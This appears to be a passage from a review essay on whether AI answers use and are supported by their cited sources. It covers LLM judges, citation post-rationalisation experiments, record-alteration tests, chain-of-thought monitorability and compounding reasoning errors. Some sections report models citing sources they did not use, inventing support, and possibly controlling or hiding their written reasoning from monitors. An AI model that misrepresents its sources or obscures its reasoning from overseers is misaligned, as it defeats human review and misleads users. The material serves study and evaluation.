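For the first annotator, chance alone would give 39.6% agreement, so κ is (0.914 − 0.396)/(1 − 0.396), or about 0.86. For the second annotator, κ is 0.81, and between the two annotators it is 0.85. So the judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

When the judge was wrong, it was usually too strict. Both annotators accepted all 30 claims that it had rated fully supported, but they also accepted four or five of the 30 that it had rated partly supported. If the same proportion applies to Opus 5, its true support rate is about 45–47% instead of 37%. Because the sample is small, the judge could still be wrong about up to about 10% of the claims it passes, even though it made no mistakes on the 30 checked.

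The task was deliberately easy, since the guidelines contained an answer to every question. The study didn't test what models do when the evidence is missing, or whether the answers were clinically correct and complete. An answer of 20 mg with quotations from records 1 and 2 could get full marks even if the patient takes drug E. The judge also received only the quotation, so it couldn't detect that "give drug D together with drug E" follows the words "Do not".

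### Auditing legal answers claim by claim

A system can also run a judge on every answer and show the verdicts to the reader. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for legal questions. A Drafter writes each answer in a fixed order: conclusion, rule, explanation, application and conclusion again. A Critic then splits the explanation and application into single claims and labels each as supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited. Both use the same underlying model, but the Critic works in a separate context with only the question, the retrieved passages and the draft. It doesn't see the Drafter's reasoning, which might lead it to repeat the same mistake.

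On 185 questions, GANDR reached a "strict accuracy" of 70.8%, compared with 59.5% for the best of five alternatives built on the same model. An answer counts as correct if its conclusion is right and every citation leads to a passage that the search returned, so the measure tests whether the sources exist but not whether they support the claims. Two systems that made more model calls but did not check citations this way scored only 21.6%. In one of them, a "researcher" invented labels for legal doctrines and a "writer" cited them.

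Qian and colleagues make clear that the Critic didn't cause GANDR's lead. The system releases a draft as soon as ordinary software confirms that the five parts are there, regardless of the Critic's assessment of the claims. In 912 of 925 runs, the draft passed this format check on the first attempt. In the other 13, it failed three times and the system failed closed, marking the answer as not passed and returning it with the audit. Because failing closed depends only on the format check, it protects the reader from badly structured answers but not from unsupported ones.

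In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether a contract covers ownership of intellectual property. The system's answer includes the claim that it doesn't, and cites a clause about revenue sharing. The Critic correctly labels the claim unsupported, but the system releases the answer anyway. No single clause can show that a contract leaves something out, though, and the system would have to know that it had seen the whole contract.

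The team tested a version that held back any answer unless the Critic approved 95% of its claims. Strict accuracy fell to 48.1% because the rewritten drafts got worse, and 92.7% of runs ended in failure, too many for a lawyer to keep using the system.

The Critic isn't accurate enough for that role anyway. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 of the claims it had checked and agreed with each other on 131. Of these, the Critic flagged 87.5% of the claims that the annotators judged not to be supported, and 80.2% of its flags were correct. These percentages correspond to 77 correct flags, 19 false alarms and 11 missed claims. The Critic therefore marked the other 35 claims as supported, but the annotators disagreed with it on 11 of them, or 31%.

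That 31% matters more to a lawyer than the 87.5%. The researchers picked equal numbers of claims for each of the Critic's four labels, so three quarters of the sample were claims it had flagged. Suppose that in ordinary use it flags only 20 claims in 100. At the same error rates, about 16 of those flags would be justified, and about 25 of the 80 unflagged claims would be unsupported. The Critic would catch only about 40% of the unsupported claims.

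### How far to trust a model that judges support

Different judges can give very different results for the same answers. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) had five judges check citations in answers to scientific questions. The share judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Three of the judges also disagreed about which citations were unsupported, with one accepting 60–80% of those another flagged. A buyer can therefore learn very little from a vendor's report of "3% unsupported" unless the vendor names the judge.

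People don't fully agree about support either. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 95.0% of claims and with another, who labelled different claims, on 90.2%. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement. Legal citations require another judgment, because a faithful quotation may come from a rule that doesn't apply to the case. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) scores existence, fidelity and applicability separately, and its model judge agreed closely with an expert (κ = 0.82).

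A judge also needs the right evidence. Ahmed and colleagues asked three fast, inexpensive models to rate how verifiable answers about rare diseases were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Answers written from memory scored 4.34, and those based on the knowledge graph scored 4.59. When the judges were then given the results of the PubMed lookup, the score for answers from memory fell to 1.38, while the score for those based on the knowledge graph rose to 4.65. Without the lookup, the judges had apparently rated how well referenced the answers looked.

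If a judge's error rates are known, it is possible to correct for them. Let θ be the true share of supported claims, q₁ the share of supported claims that the judge accepts, and q₀ the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. The share of all claims that it accepts is then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

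θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of supported claims, rejects 85% of unsupported ones, and accepts 80% of a system's claims overall. The true share of supported claims is then (0.80 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15), or about 81%, and about 3.5% of the accepted claims are unsupported. If only half of the system's claims were supported, about 14% of those accepted by the same judge would be unsupported. The chance that an accepted claim is unsupported therefore depends on the system as well as the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction is unreliable for weak judges, because the denominator approaches zero.

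A more serious problem is that error rates measured on one collection don't hold for another. On SciFact, a test set of scientific claims, the strictest judge that Goo and colleagues used accepted 25% of the supported claims and 3% of the unsupported ones. At those rates, it would accept at most 25% of any collection, but it accepted more than 80% of the citations in the scientific answers.

They also propose a method, called conformal calibration, that guarantees a minimum share of unsupported citations caught. The judge gives each citation a score for how likely the source is to support the claim. People collect n citations that they know to be unsupported, and sort them by score from lowest to highest. To catch at least a share 1 − α of unsupported citations, the system flags everything up to the score in position

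k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 known bad citations and a target of 90%, k is 90. A new bad citation is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places among or around the 99 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of scoring no higher than the 90th.

The guarantee holds only if new bad citations resemble the ones collected for calibration. The researchers first used passages from elsewhere in the same paper, which are easy to recognise as not supporting the claim. A threshold that caught 90% of these caught only 37% of the bad citations in SciFact, where the source is on topic but doesn't establish the claim. Calibrating on realistic examples restores the guarantee, but people then have to review more citations.

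A hospital would therefore have to collect unsupported citations from its own system. It needs at least 99 examples to guarantee catching 99% of unsupported citations. If 5% of the system's citations are unsupported, staff would have to check about 2,000 by hand to find 99.

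## Whether the model used the sources and reasoning it shows

A source can fully support a claim that the model produced without it. A reviewer can judge support by comparing the claim with the source, but can't tell from the finished page whether the source influenced the answer.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, illustrate the difference between correct and faithful citations with the question "What is the capital of Germany?" A model given a passage stating that the capital is Berlin may read the passage, answer "Berlin" and cite it. It may also answer from memory and then cite the passage because it agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The answer and citation are the same in both cases, so checking whether the passage supports the answer can't distinguish them. That check would catch a model that cites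 a passage about Berlin's nightlife just because the words match.

Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the statement and causally affected it. Some systems can't meet this definition because they write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Others give the model the passages first and have it cite them as it writes, which allows the passages to affect the answer but doesn't guarantee that they do.

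### Moving a citation with a few planted words

If a model cites a passage because it drew on that passage, adding a few irrelevant words to another one shouldn't change the citation. Wallat and colleagues tested this on Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They used 1,444 real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer.

1. Search software picked five short Wikipedia passages for each question, and the model wrote an answer with citations.
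2. The researchers took a cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. The researchers looked for the same phrase in the new answer and checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

The phrase reappeared in 63–70% of the new answers. When it did, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time if it had previously judged the passage relevant but not cited it, 55% if it had cited the passage for something else, and 12% if the passage was chosen at random. Wallat and colleagues conclude that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

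In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment in September with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model about a fifteenth the size of Command R+. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in its input.

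They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they ran the same passages without them and subtracted:

effect of planting = share citing the passage with the words − share citing it without them

In the main version of the test, the researchers plant the words in a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite. Removing the words restores the original input. Because the researchers also turned off randomness in the model's word choice, the model then gives its original answer again, so the setup guarantees that the control is zero.

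Comparing results with and without the planted words matters more when the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. When the researchers counted citations anywhere in the answer, the model cited such passages 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them. The researchers had picked these passages because the answer cited them, so the high rate doesn't show that planting caused the citations. When they counted only citations on the sentence in question, planting had an effect in 11–20% of cases. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations on the planted phrase itself, so this problem probably doesn't affect their 55%.

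Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. In this kind of training, a program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, and the training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The table shows how often each model switched its citation to the altered passage in the main test:

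| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The researchers describe the original model's result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. That fits two of the three Wikipedia sets, but the rate across all three is about one in eight. The rate on RAGTruth is lower, and the researchers can't tell whether that is because of the web text or the longer answers.

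Training that rewarded correct answers brought no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's rate on RAGTruth, which was 3 percentage points worse than the original model's. The study would probably have detected a change of 7 points, but it may have missed a smaller improvement. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, although their developers had trained them to run their own searches, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions. Still, the result is unsurprising, since the rewards didn't depend on which passage the model cited.

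Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model during training whenever its citation follows planted words. This would require few resources, but a model could learn to ignore the planted words and still answer from memory.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Wallat and colleagues found 57% and Khan and Bhuyan later found 14% on the same set of questions, partly because Wallat and colleagues left out cases where the phrase didn't reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. If none of the omitted cases counted as a switch, including them would lower the 57% to about 36–40%. The control doesn't explain the gap, because it is zero in the version of the test that produced both figures.

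The citation format probably matters as well. Command R+ can attach several sources to one phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence and threw out answers that broke this rule, so their model had to drop the right source to cite the wrong one. The models, the search software and the length of the planted phrases also differed. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown.

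Neither figure measures the share of ordinary citations that point to unused sources. In the Joker example, the model may have taken "Heath Ledger" from the article both times and attached the wrong citation number the second time. A model that ignores the planted words may have answered from memory and chosen a sensible citation afterwards. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than either estimate. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that a model that switches to citing the cartoon summary, once it contains the words "Heath Ledger plays the", is arguably obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

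The experiments do show that a few matching words can be enough to attract a citation. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, reached a similar conclusion by studying the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the output. The parts that determine whether the model adds a citation relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether a passage mentions the same person or thing as the answer. All these experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026, so the rates may not apply to those newer models.

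### Changing the record or taking it away

Changing the fact itself is a more direct test of whether the model used the passages. *Cited but Unused* (2026) finds a value that appears in both the answer and the passages but not in the question, replaces it throughout the passages with a false one, and runs the model again. If the new answer contains the false value, the model used the passages, and if it contains the original value, the model answered from memory. The test discards answers that contain both values or neither.

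The same test works for drug D. Changing record 1 to 30 mg in a test copy should change the answer to 15 mg. The new value has to be plausible, because a model that normally follows the records might reject a dose of 4,000 mg, and the tester would then wrongly conclude that the model answers from memory.

Another approach is to remove a source and see what changes. Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, gave a small model ten passages per question and then reran it without each passage in turn. They scored a passage's influence as

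influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in its citations

where both changes run from 0 to 1. In their worked example, which asks whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model answered correctly and its citations matched the expected sources. But one of the cited sources had only a weak influence, while seven uncited ones changed the output.

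This pattern is less serious than it sounds, because the threshold for "influential" is normally the median score for that question, so about half of the passages count as influential automatically. The score also counts a harmless rewording as a change in the answer. Faizan and Alharthi ran the model on 7,405 questions but switched off the removal test for that run to save computing time, so they don't report how common the pattern is.

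Removing a passage can also fail to show that the model used it. A model that copied "Berlin" from a passage will still give that answer without the passage if it also remembers Germany's capital. Changing the passage to name Bonn would reveal the copying, because a model that copies would answer "Bonn".

### Reasoning that the model writes down

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For drug D, it might say that 25 is below 30, that record 2 therefore applies, and that half of 40 is 20. The model could write the same steps if it had already reached 20 mg from memory. Much of its computation never appears as text, so the written steps may not show what produced the answer, even when they are logically valid.

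Reviewers often can't see the full text of a model's reasoning. According to the vendor documentation that Ansari surveyed, OpenAI returns a summary instead of the original, and Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models omit the reasoning text by default. A summary may leave out steps in the original, which may itself leave out steps the model took.

Written reasoning is most informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. In a replication for the Second Look Fellowship, Dhoot gave eleven models questions with hints. The models readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones. When a hint required a calculation, they had to write the calculation out, so a reader could see where the answer came from. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, similarly finds that longer chains of thought usually reveal more about a model's behaviour, and that the leading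 models' reasoning is generally but not perfectly informative. A model hardly needs to write down steps as easy as comparing 25 with 30 and halving 40, so the displayed steps are weak evidence of how it arrived at 20 mg.

The range of problems that models can solve without writing is growing. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, connect this ability to how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The usual measure is perplexity:

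perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. Models with a lower perplexity were better at reasoning without writing, and some changes in design improved the ability further. The evidence that draganover (2026) collected in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* shows the same correlation. The UK AI Security Institute has likewise found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes.

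This is awkward for developers because lower perplexity is one of their goals. A more capable model may get more doses right but give the reviewer a less complete account of how it reached them.

A model might also adjust what its reasoning shows. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported how often 13 models followed instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. The models complied in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases, and one model's rate fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found this reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. But Wang and colleagues found in November that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can both increase this control, so the March result is a poor guide to how future models will behave.

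In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that training a model by rewarding correct answers sometimes makes its reasoning reflect its internal calculations better, but only with suitable training data. Variety in the data was especially important. This is consistent with Khan and Bhuyan, because a model could reason more openly and still attach the wrong citation.

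Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a reward that measures how much a reader can learn about a model's output from its reasoning. Training with this reward made the reasoning more consistent with the output. Consistency alone doesn't prove that the model used the reasoning, since a justification invented afterwards can also be consistent with the answer. But in models with ordinary reasoning, the training also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer, which is closer to what a reviewer wants.

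### Does use matter if the source supports the claim?

There is a good argument that reviewers shouldn't care about any of this:

1. A reviewer wants to know whether the claim is true.
2. If a record is accurate and supports the claim, the claim is true.
3. The reviewer can check the record's accuracy and its support for the claim without knowing how the model reached the claim.
4. So once both checks succeed, it doesn't matter whether the model used the record.

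The second premise follows from the definition of support, although the support has to be complete. Records 1 and 2, for example, don't establish that a patient who takes drug E may have 20 mg. The third premise is true in principle, and also in practice for a single sentence with a short quotation. The conclusion therefore seems right for one claim that somebody has fully checked. The same goes for displayed reasoning. If the steps lead validly from accurate records to the answer, they establish the answer even if the model found it in some other way.

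The first premise is the weak one, because reviewers usually want to know more than whether one claim is true. When the model consulted a record matters less than whether a different record would have changed its answer. Lawyers often remember a rule and look up the statute afterwards, and people still accept the citation. But a competent lawyer who found that the statute had changed would change the advice. A model that cites a record after settling on its answer might also revise the answer if the record contradicted it, or it might cite the record regardless.

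This matters once somebody corrects a record. Suppose the hospital's records in February support all 1,000 of the model's answers about drug D, but the model produced 200 of them from memory. In March the hospital lowers the dose in record 1 from 40 mg to 30 mg. If the model keeps working the same way, about 200 of the next 1,000 answers will still be based on the old dose. A February audit of whether the records supported the answers would have given this system the same perfect score as one that always uses the records.

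A fresh check of support would catch the error, since half of 30 isn't 20, but the hospital would have to keep checking every answer. If it had evidence that the model uses its records, it could correct one record and rely on that to change all the answers that depend on it.

If record 1 misprints the dose as 80 mg, a model that faithfully uses the record will give the wrong dose, whereas one that answers from memory might get it right. Models do sometimes override a table they were given. A hospital should still prefer the model that uses the records, because staff can find and correct a misprint for everyone at once, but they can't correct a dose in the model's memory.

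The argument also doesn't cover claims that a source only partly supports, which are common. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 advised starting aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation didn't mention the 12 weeks. Suppose details a model takes from a guideline are wrong 1% of the time, and details it adds from memory are wrong 15% of the time. A reviewer who knew that the model had taken the 12 weeks from the guideline would have much less reason to worry, and would know where to look for the missing sentence. A reviewer who didn't know this would have to treat the detail as unverified.

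A hospital faces a similar problem when it decides whether to rely on a model for its next question. A vendor may test the model on 100 common drugs and find that the records support every answer. But the model could pass this test from memory, because its training text mentions common drugs thousands of times. It would then do badly on a new drug, or on a local rule that exists only in the hospital's records. Good results on past questions are evidence about future ones only if the method that produced them will still work.

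The hospital can find out by altering records in a test copy, as described above. It could alter 300 randomly chosen records, one at a time, and check whether the answer changes as it should. If it does every time, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model ignores fewer than about 1% of such changes, because a model that ignored 1% would pass all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. Calculating the expected answers is most of the work, but pharmacists can reuse them when the vendor replaces the model and the hospital has to repeat the test.

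## How an answer can fail although its records are sound

Altering records in a test copy of the knowledge base shows whether a model uses them. But a model can use every record it cites and still make a mistake between reading them and answering.

Drug D can illustrate five ways this happens. Suppose record 4 gives a separate maximum of 20 mg a day for children, and every patient in the table is an adult.

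| Failure | What the model does | Its answer | What the records require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong record selected | Halves the children's maximum for a patient with a filtration rate of 25 | 10 mg | 20 mg |
| Condition dropped | Halves the dose for a patient with a rate of 60, although record 2 applies only below 30 | 20 mg | 40 mg |
| Invalid inference | Reasons that a rate of 12 is so low that the dose must be halved twice | 10 mg | 20 mg |
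| Wrong calculation | Works out the filtration rate from a blood test as 35 instead of 25, so it doesn't apply record 2 | 40 mg | 20 mg |
| Relevant record omitted | Overlooks record 3 for a patient who has a rate of 25 and takes drug E | 20 mg | Do not give drug D |

All four records are authentic and accurate. Software that checks whether the cited records exist and the quotations are exact would find nothing wrong with any of these answers. A person who compared the records with the patient's details could catch the first four errors. The omission is harder to catch, because records 1 and 2 lead to 20 mg for anyone who doesn't know about record 3.

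Checking one step at a time can also mislead. In the fourth row, the model's next step is that 35 isn't below 30, so record 2 doesn't apply. This inference is valid but depends on the earlier mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) treats propagated errors as a separate type, alongside invalid steps and steps with no basis in the source. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish steps that are wrong in themselves from steps that are missing or redundant. The omitted record is a missing step, so every step the model did write may be correct.

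### A cause from outside the data

A model can also add information that is not in its records. In 2026 the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, worked with government agencies in Brazil and Uruguay on assistants that answer questions from official datasets. The Uruguayan assistant used the National Energy Balance, which covers energy imports, generation and installed capacity. According to the foundation's *mcp for open data portals trust depends on understanding the data* (2026), the assistant partly attributed changes in these data to "climate factors", although the dataset contained no climate data.

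The explanation may be true, since Uruguay gets much of its electricity from rivers and wind. But nothing in the dataset could establish it, and a link to the dataset would have made it look official. The foundation concludes that somebody who knows the data has to review such answers during development. Its account omits the question, the model and the number of times this happened, so the case shows that the failure occurs but not how common it is.

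Better access to the same data wouldn't have helped. The World Economic Forum's *How organizations can publish knowledge that AI can use responsibly* (2026) points out that an organisation can be the authority on a statistic but not on its causes. On its web page for the Uruguayan prototype, *Open Data Chat*, the foundation nevertheless promises that every reply is accurate and uses none of the AI's own knowledge. The developers may have improved the prototype since the climate answer, but official files can't guarantee either claim while a language model writes the sentences around the figures.

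The pilots ended in September with a field guide, whose advice includes separating facts from interpretation and validating arithmetic (Open Knowledge Foundation, *New Field Guide*, 2026). *Traceable AI Answers for Public Data* (Thaimai, 2026) lists a standard format for citations as one of the next steps. Such a format would help readers find the figures, but it wouldn't have caught the climate claim, because there was nothing to cite for it.

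### Right answers with wrong steps

Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, found that a high test score is poor evidence of sound reasoning in explanations of software security flaws, because bad steps often don't lead to wrong answers. One such security flaw, called use-after-free, occurs when a program gives up a piece of memory and then uses it anyway.

In one paper's opening example, a function removes an entry from an index, releases the entry's memory, and then mistakenly reads the entry's name to log it. A model correctly reported a use-after-free error, but it relied on an outdated comment in the code and assumed that removing the entry from the index had already released the memory. A programmer who trusted this explanation would repair the wrong line.

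A manual audit used 64 pairs of functions, each made up of a vulnerable version and a repaired one. Four models judged whether each function was vulnerable and explained why, and two security experts examined each response. The models' verdicts were right 46–60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The models called both versions vulnerable in 33–58% of the pairs and identified the correct type of flaw in only 3–16% of the vulnerable functions.

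Between 19% and 34% of the explanations relied on claims that the experts couldn't verify from the code provided. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 declared one function safe based on what it described as an accepted Linux kernel convention. It also cited outside knowledge, such as previously reported flaws, in 44% of its responses, and 61% of those claims were wrong. According to the paper's abstract, about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the manual audit's results table doesn't show where this figure comes from.

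Hu and colleagues then had six models write their reasoning in a fixed format that software could compare with the code. Reasoning errors were about equally common whether the verdict was right or wrong. In each group, 39% of the records described a memory operation with the wrong effect or in the wrong order. The verdict contradicted the model's recorded reasoning in 64% of the correct cases and 59% of the incorrect ones.

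These results are less surprising given that there are only two possible verdicts. A model that reasons badly will still be right about half the time, so a correct verdict is weak evidence of good reasoning. A model is much less likely to guess correctly when the answer is one name among thousands.

Multiple-choice questions in medicine have the same weakness. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Training raised its accuracy from 74.7% to 84.1%, counting the most common of 64 answers to each question. But the reasoning got worse, according to another model that judged each step separately. On the 784 questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly both before and after training, the share of steps with a factual error rose from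 22.1% to 37.5%.

On one question, for instance, the trained model chose the right option but confused the kidneys' ability to dilute urine with their ability to concentrate it. Two clinicians each labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and both found errors were about 13 percentage points more common after training. The answer to such a question is a single letter, so scoring it tests very little of the medicine in the explanation.

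Jiang and colleagues warn against treating their percentages as true error rates, because baselines differ greatly between judges. Qwen3-8B is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026. In *MERLIN-DDx* (2026), two clinician co-authors reviewed a larger model's reasons for its diagnoses in 42 hospital admissions. They judged about 92% of the reasons valid, but found that only 67% of its reasons for choosing a specific diagnosis code supported that code. A model's reasons may therefore support a general conclusion but not a precise one.

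Giving a model the correct answer doesn't make faulty reasoning steps much easier for it to find. Ling and colleagues had four models look for three kinds of fault in reasoning, with and without the correct answer. The answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons, one for each model and kind of fault.

### How much of an answer comes from the graph

A correct answer can also hide a step that the model took from memory. To answer which American directors have worked with winners of the Oscar for Best Actor, a system can look up the actors and their directors in a knowledge graph and then judge from memory who is American. In an example from *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026), such a system wrongly includes Tom Hooper, who is British.

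They propose a measure of how much a system relies on the graph, called the Knowledge Grounded Rate. Each answer gets a weight w:

- 1 if it comes entirely from queries to the graph
- 0.5 if the graph supplies candidates and the model chooses among them with the help of its memory
- 0 if it comes from the model's memory alone

The rate for N answers is the average weight:

KGR = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

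CCoR turns a condition such as "American" into a further query. Its developers tested it against two older systems on 500 questions that all contain an explicit condition.

| System | Language model | Questions with a right answer | Knowledge Grounded Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think-on-Graph | GPT-4.1 mini | 50.8% | 24.2% |
| Plan-on-Graph | GPT-4.1 mini | 54.2% | 36.4% |
| CCoR | GPT-4.1 mini | 68.4% | 61.9% |
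| CCoR | GPT-5.4 mini | 70.2% | 77.3% |

The share of answers that come entirely from the graph can be lower than the rate, but not higher. A rate of 62% could mean that 62% of the answers came entirely from the graph and the rest from memory, or that 24% came entirely from the graph and the other 76% only partly. For Plan-on-Graph, the share is at most 36.4%, but the system got 54.2% of the questions right, so at least 32% of its correct answers depended partly or wholly on memory. A test that scored only the answers would not have detected this reliance on memory.

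A high rate doesn't guarantee correct answers, because the model still selects which relations to follow through the graph. It could get a perfect score for a query that answers a different question from the one asked.

### How errors accumulate

Even a small error rate per step matters when there are many steps. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, each of which has a 98% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and the answer is right only when all of them are, its chance of being right is

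0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

For N steps that each fail with a probability ε, *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives the general rule and a simple upper limit:

(1 − ε)^N ≤ e^(−εN)

With 50 steps, each 98% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right falls to about 36%. To get a ten-step answer right 95% of the time, a model would have to get each step right about 99.5% of the time.

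Independence is doubtful, because steps often fail for a shared reason. If the model misreads 2% of lab reports and each misreading spoils all ten steps, 98% of the answers are still right. At the other extreme, if no two steps ever fail on the same patient, the ten failure rates of 2% add up and only 80% of the answers are right. The 82% figure is therefore close to the worst case, provided that each step is still right 98% of the time when the steps follow one another.

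A mistake in one step can make later steps harder. In *Omanic*, Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 967 four-step questions. One asks which political party was founded in the home country of *Candida*'s author a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many committees of three can be formed from seven candidates. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland, the number is 35, and the party founded in 1933 is Fine Gael. The models got the last step wrong 33.0% of the time when they had to rely on their own earlier answers. The error rate fell by 4.7 percentage points when the researchers supplied the correct earlier answers.

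*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a similar effect in long tasks, where models became more likely to make mistakes after they had made some. Models that reason before answering didn't show this effect.

Multiplying the accuracy rates of the steps can also underestimate accuracy on the full question. With written reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered the four steps of Gu and colleagues' questions correctly 93.8%, 95.7%, 92.7% and 79.6% of the time. These rates multiply to about 66%, but the model got 71% of the full questions right. Guessing may explain the difference, since each question had four options. But without written reasoning, models got only about 60% of the full questions right even when they had answered all four parts correctly one at a time. Combining the parts is evidently a separate step that a list of the individual steps omits.

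The other assumption, that one wrong step always spoils the answer, is false when two errors cancel. For the patient with a filtration rate of 25 who doesn't take drug E, the model might wrongly select the children's maximum of 20 mg and also overlook record 2, so that it doesn't halve the dose. Its answer of 20 mg would be correct. For an adult with healthy kidneys, the same two errors would give half the proper maximum. If a developer fixed only the selection of the record, the answer for the patient with weak kidneys would become 40 mg, twice the safe dose. *TRUST* (2026) constructs a longer clinical example in which four errors cancel for one kind of patient but would harm others.

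How often errors cancel depends partly on how many answers are possible. If every error turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes, an even number of errors leaves the right result. The chance of a right answer is then

(1 + (1 − 2ε)^N) / 2

If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, the formula gives about an 83% chance of a correct answer, so errors that cancel out add little to that chance when errors are rare. If each step is right only 70% of the time, the formula gives almost exactly 50%, but the chance that all ten steps are right is under 3%. Nearly all the correct answers would then come from reasoning with at least two errors.

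### When the steps can be ignored

Despite all this, nobody needs to check the steps behind every answer. Some answers come with a certificate, which is material that lets anyone check the answer without trusting whoever or whatever produced it. If a model claims that 8,633 isn't a prime number and adds that it equals 89 × 97, a reader can multiply the two numbers and forget about the model. This suggests an argument about which steps matter:

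1. If an answer comes with a complete certificate, a reviewer can ignore how the model produced it.
2. Lookups and formal proofs can come with a complete certificate.
3. Explanations, recommendations and claims of completeness usually can't.
4. So unverified steps matter for explanations, recommendations and claims of completeness.

The first premise is close to true by definition, but it covers only the claim being certified. A signed copy of record 1 certifies that the hospital's stated maximum is 40 mg, but not that this is the right maximum for a patient with weak kidneys. Somebody also has to run the check with working software. As the example of the hospital's lowered dose showed, a reviewer who wants to rely on the model's next answer still has reason to care how it produced this one.

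The second premise is right about simple lookups. The certificate is the query plus an identified version of the knowledge base, and anyone can rerun the query. But many questions that look like lookups require more. Liu, Zhou and Wang give the example "What team with fight song Bow Down to Washington did Nate Robinson play for?" Their system found eight teams linked to Robinson, selected those linked to the song, and returned one, the Washington Huskies football team. Robinson also played basketball for the same university, whose teams share the song. The query probably missed the basketball team because the graph doesn't link it to the song. Rerunning the query would confirm what the graph contains, but not that only one team fits the question.

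In a formal proof, every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a small program can check it regardless of how the model found it. But the proof covers only the formal statement, which somebody had to translate from the original question. A proof that 20 mg follows from formal versions of records 1 and 2 would be valid even if nobody had translated record 3.

The third premise needs the word "usually" because some explanations are arithmetic. If a country's energy imports rose by 10 units, and oil imports rose by 10 while all others stayed the same, anyone can check from the data that oil accounts for the increase. But explaining why the country bought more oil requires evidence about what would have happened otherwise and reasons to reject other causes. No record in an energy dataset can supply these, as the climate answer in Uruguay showed.

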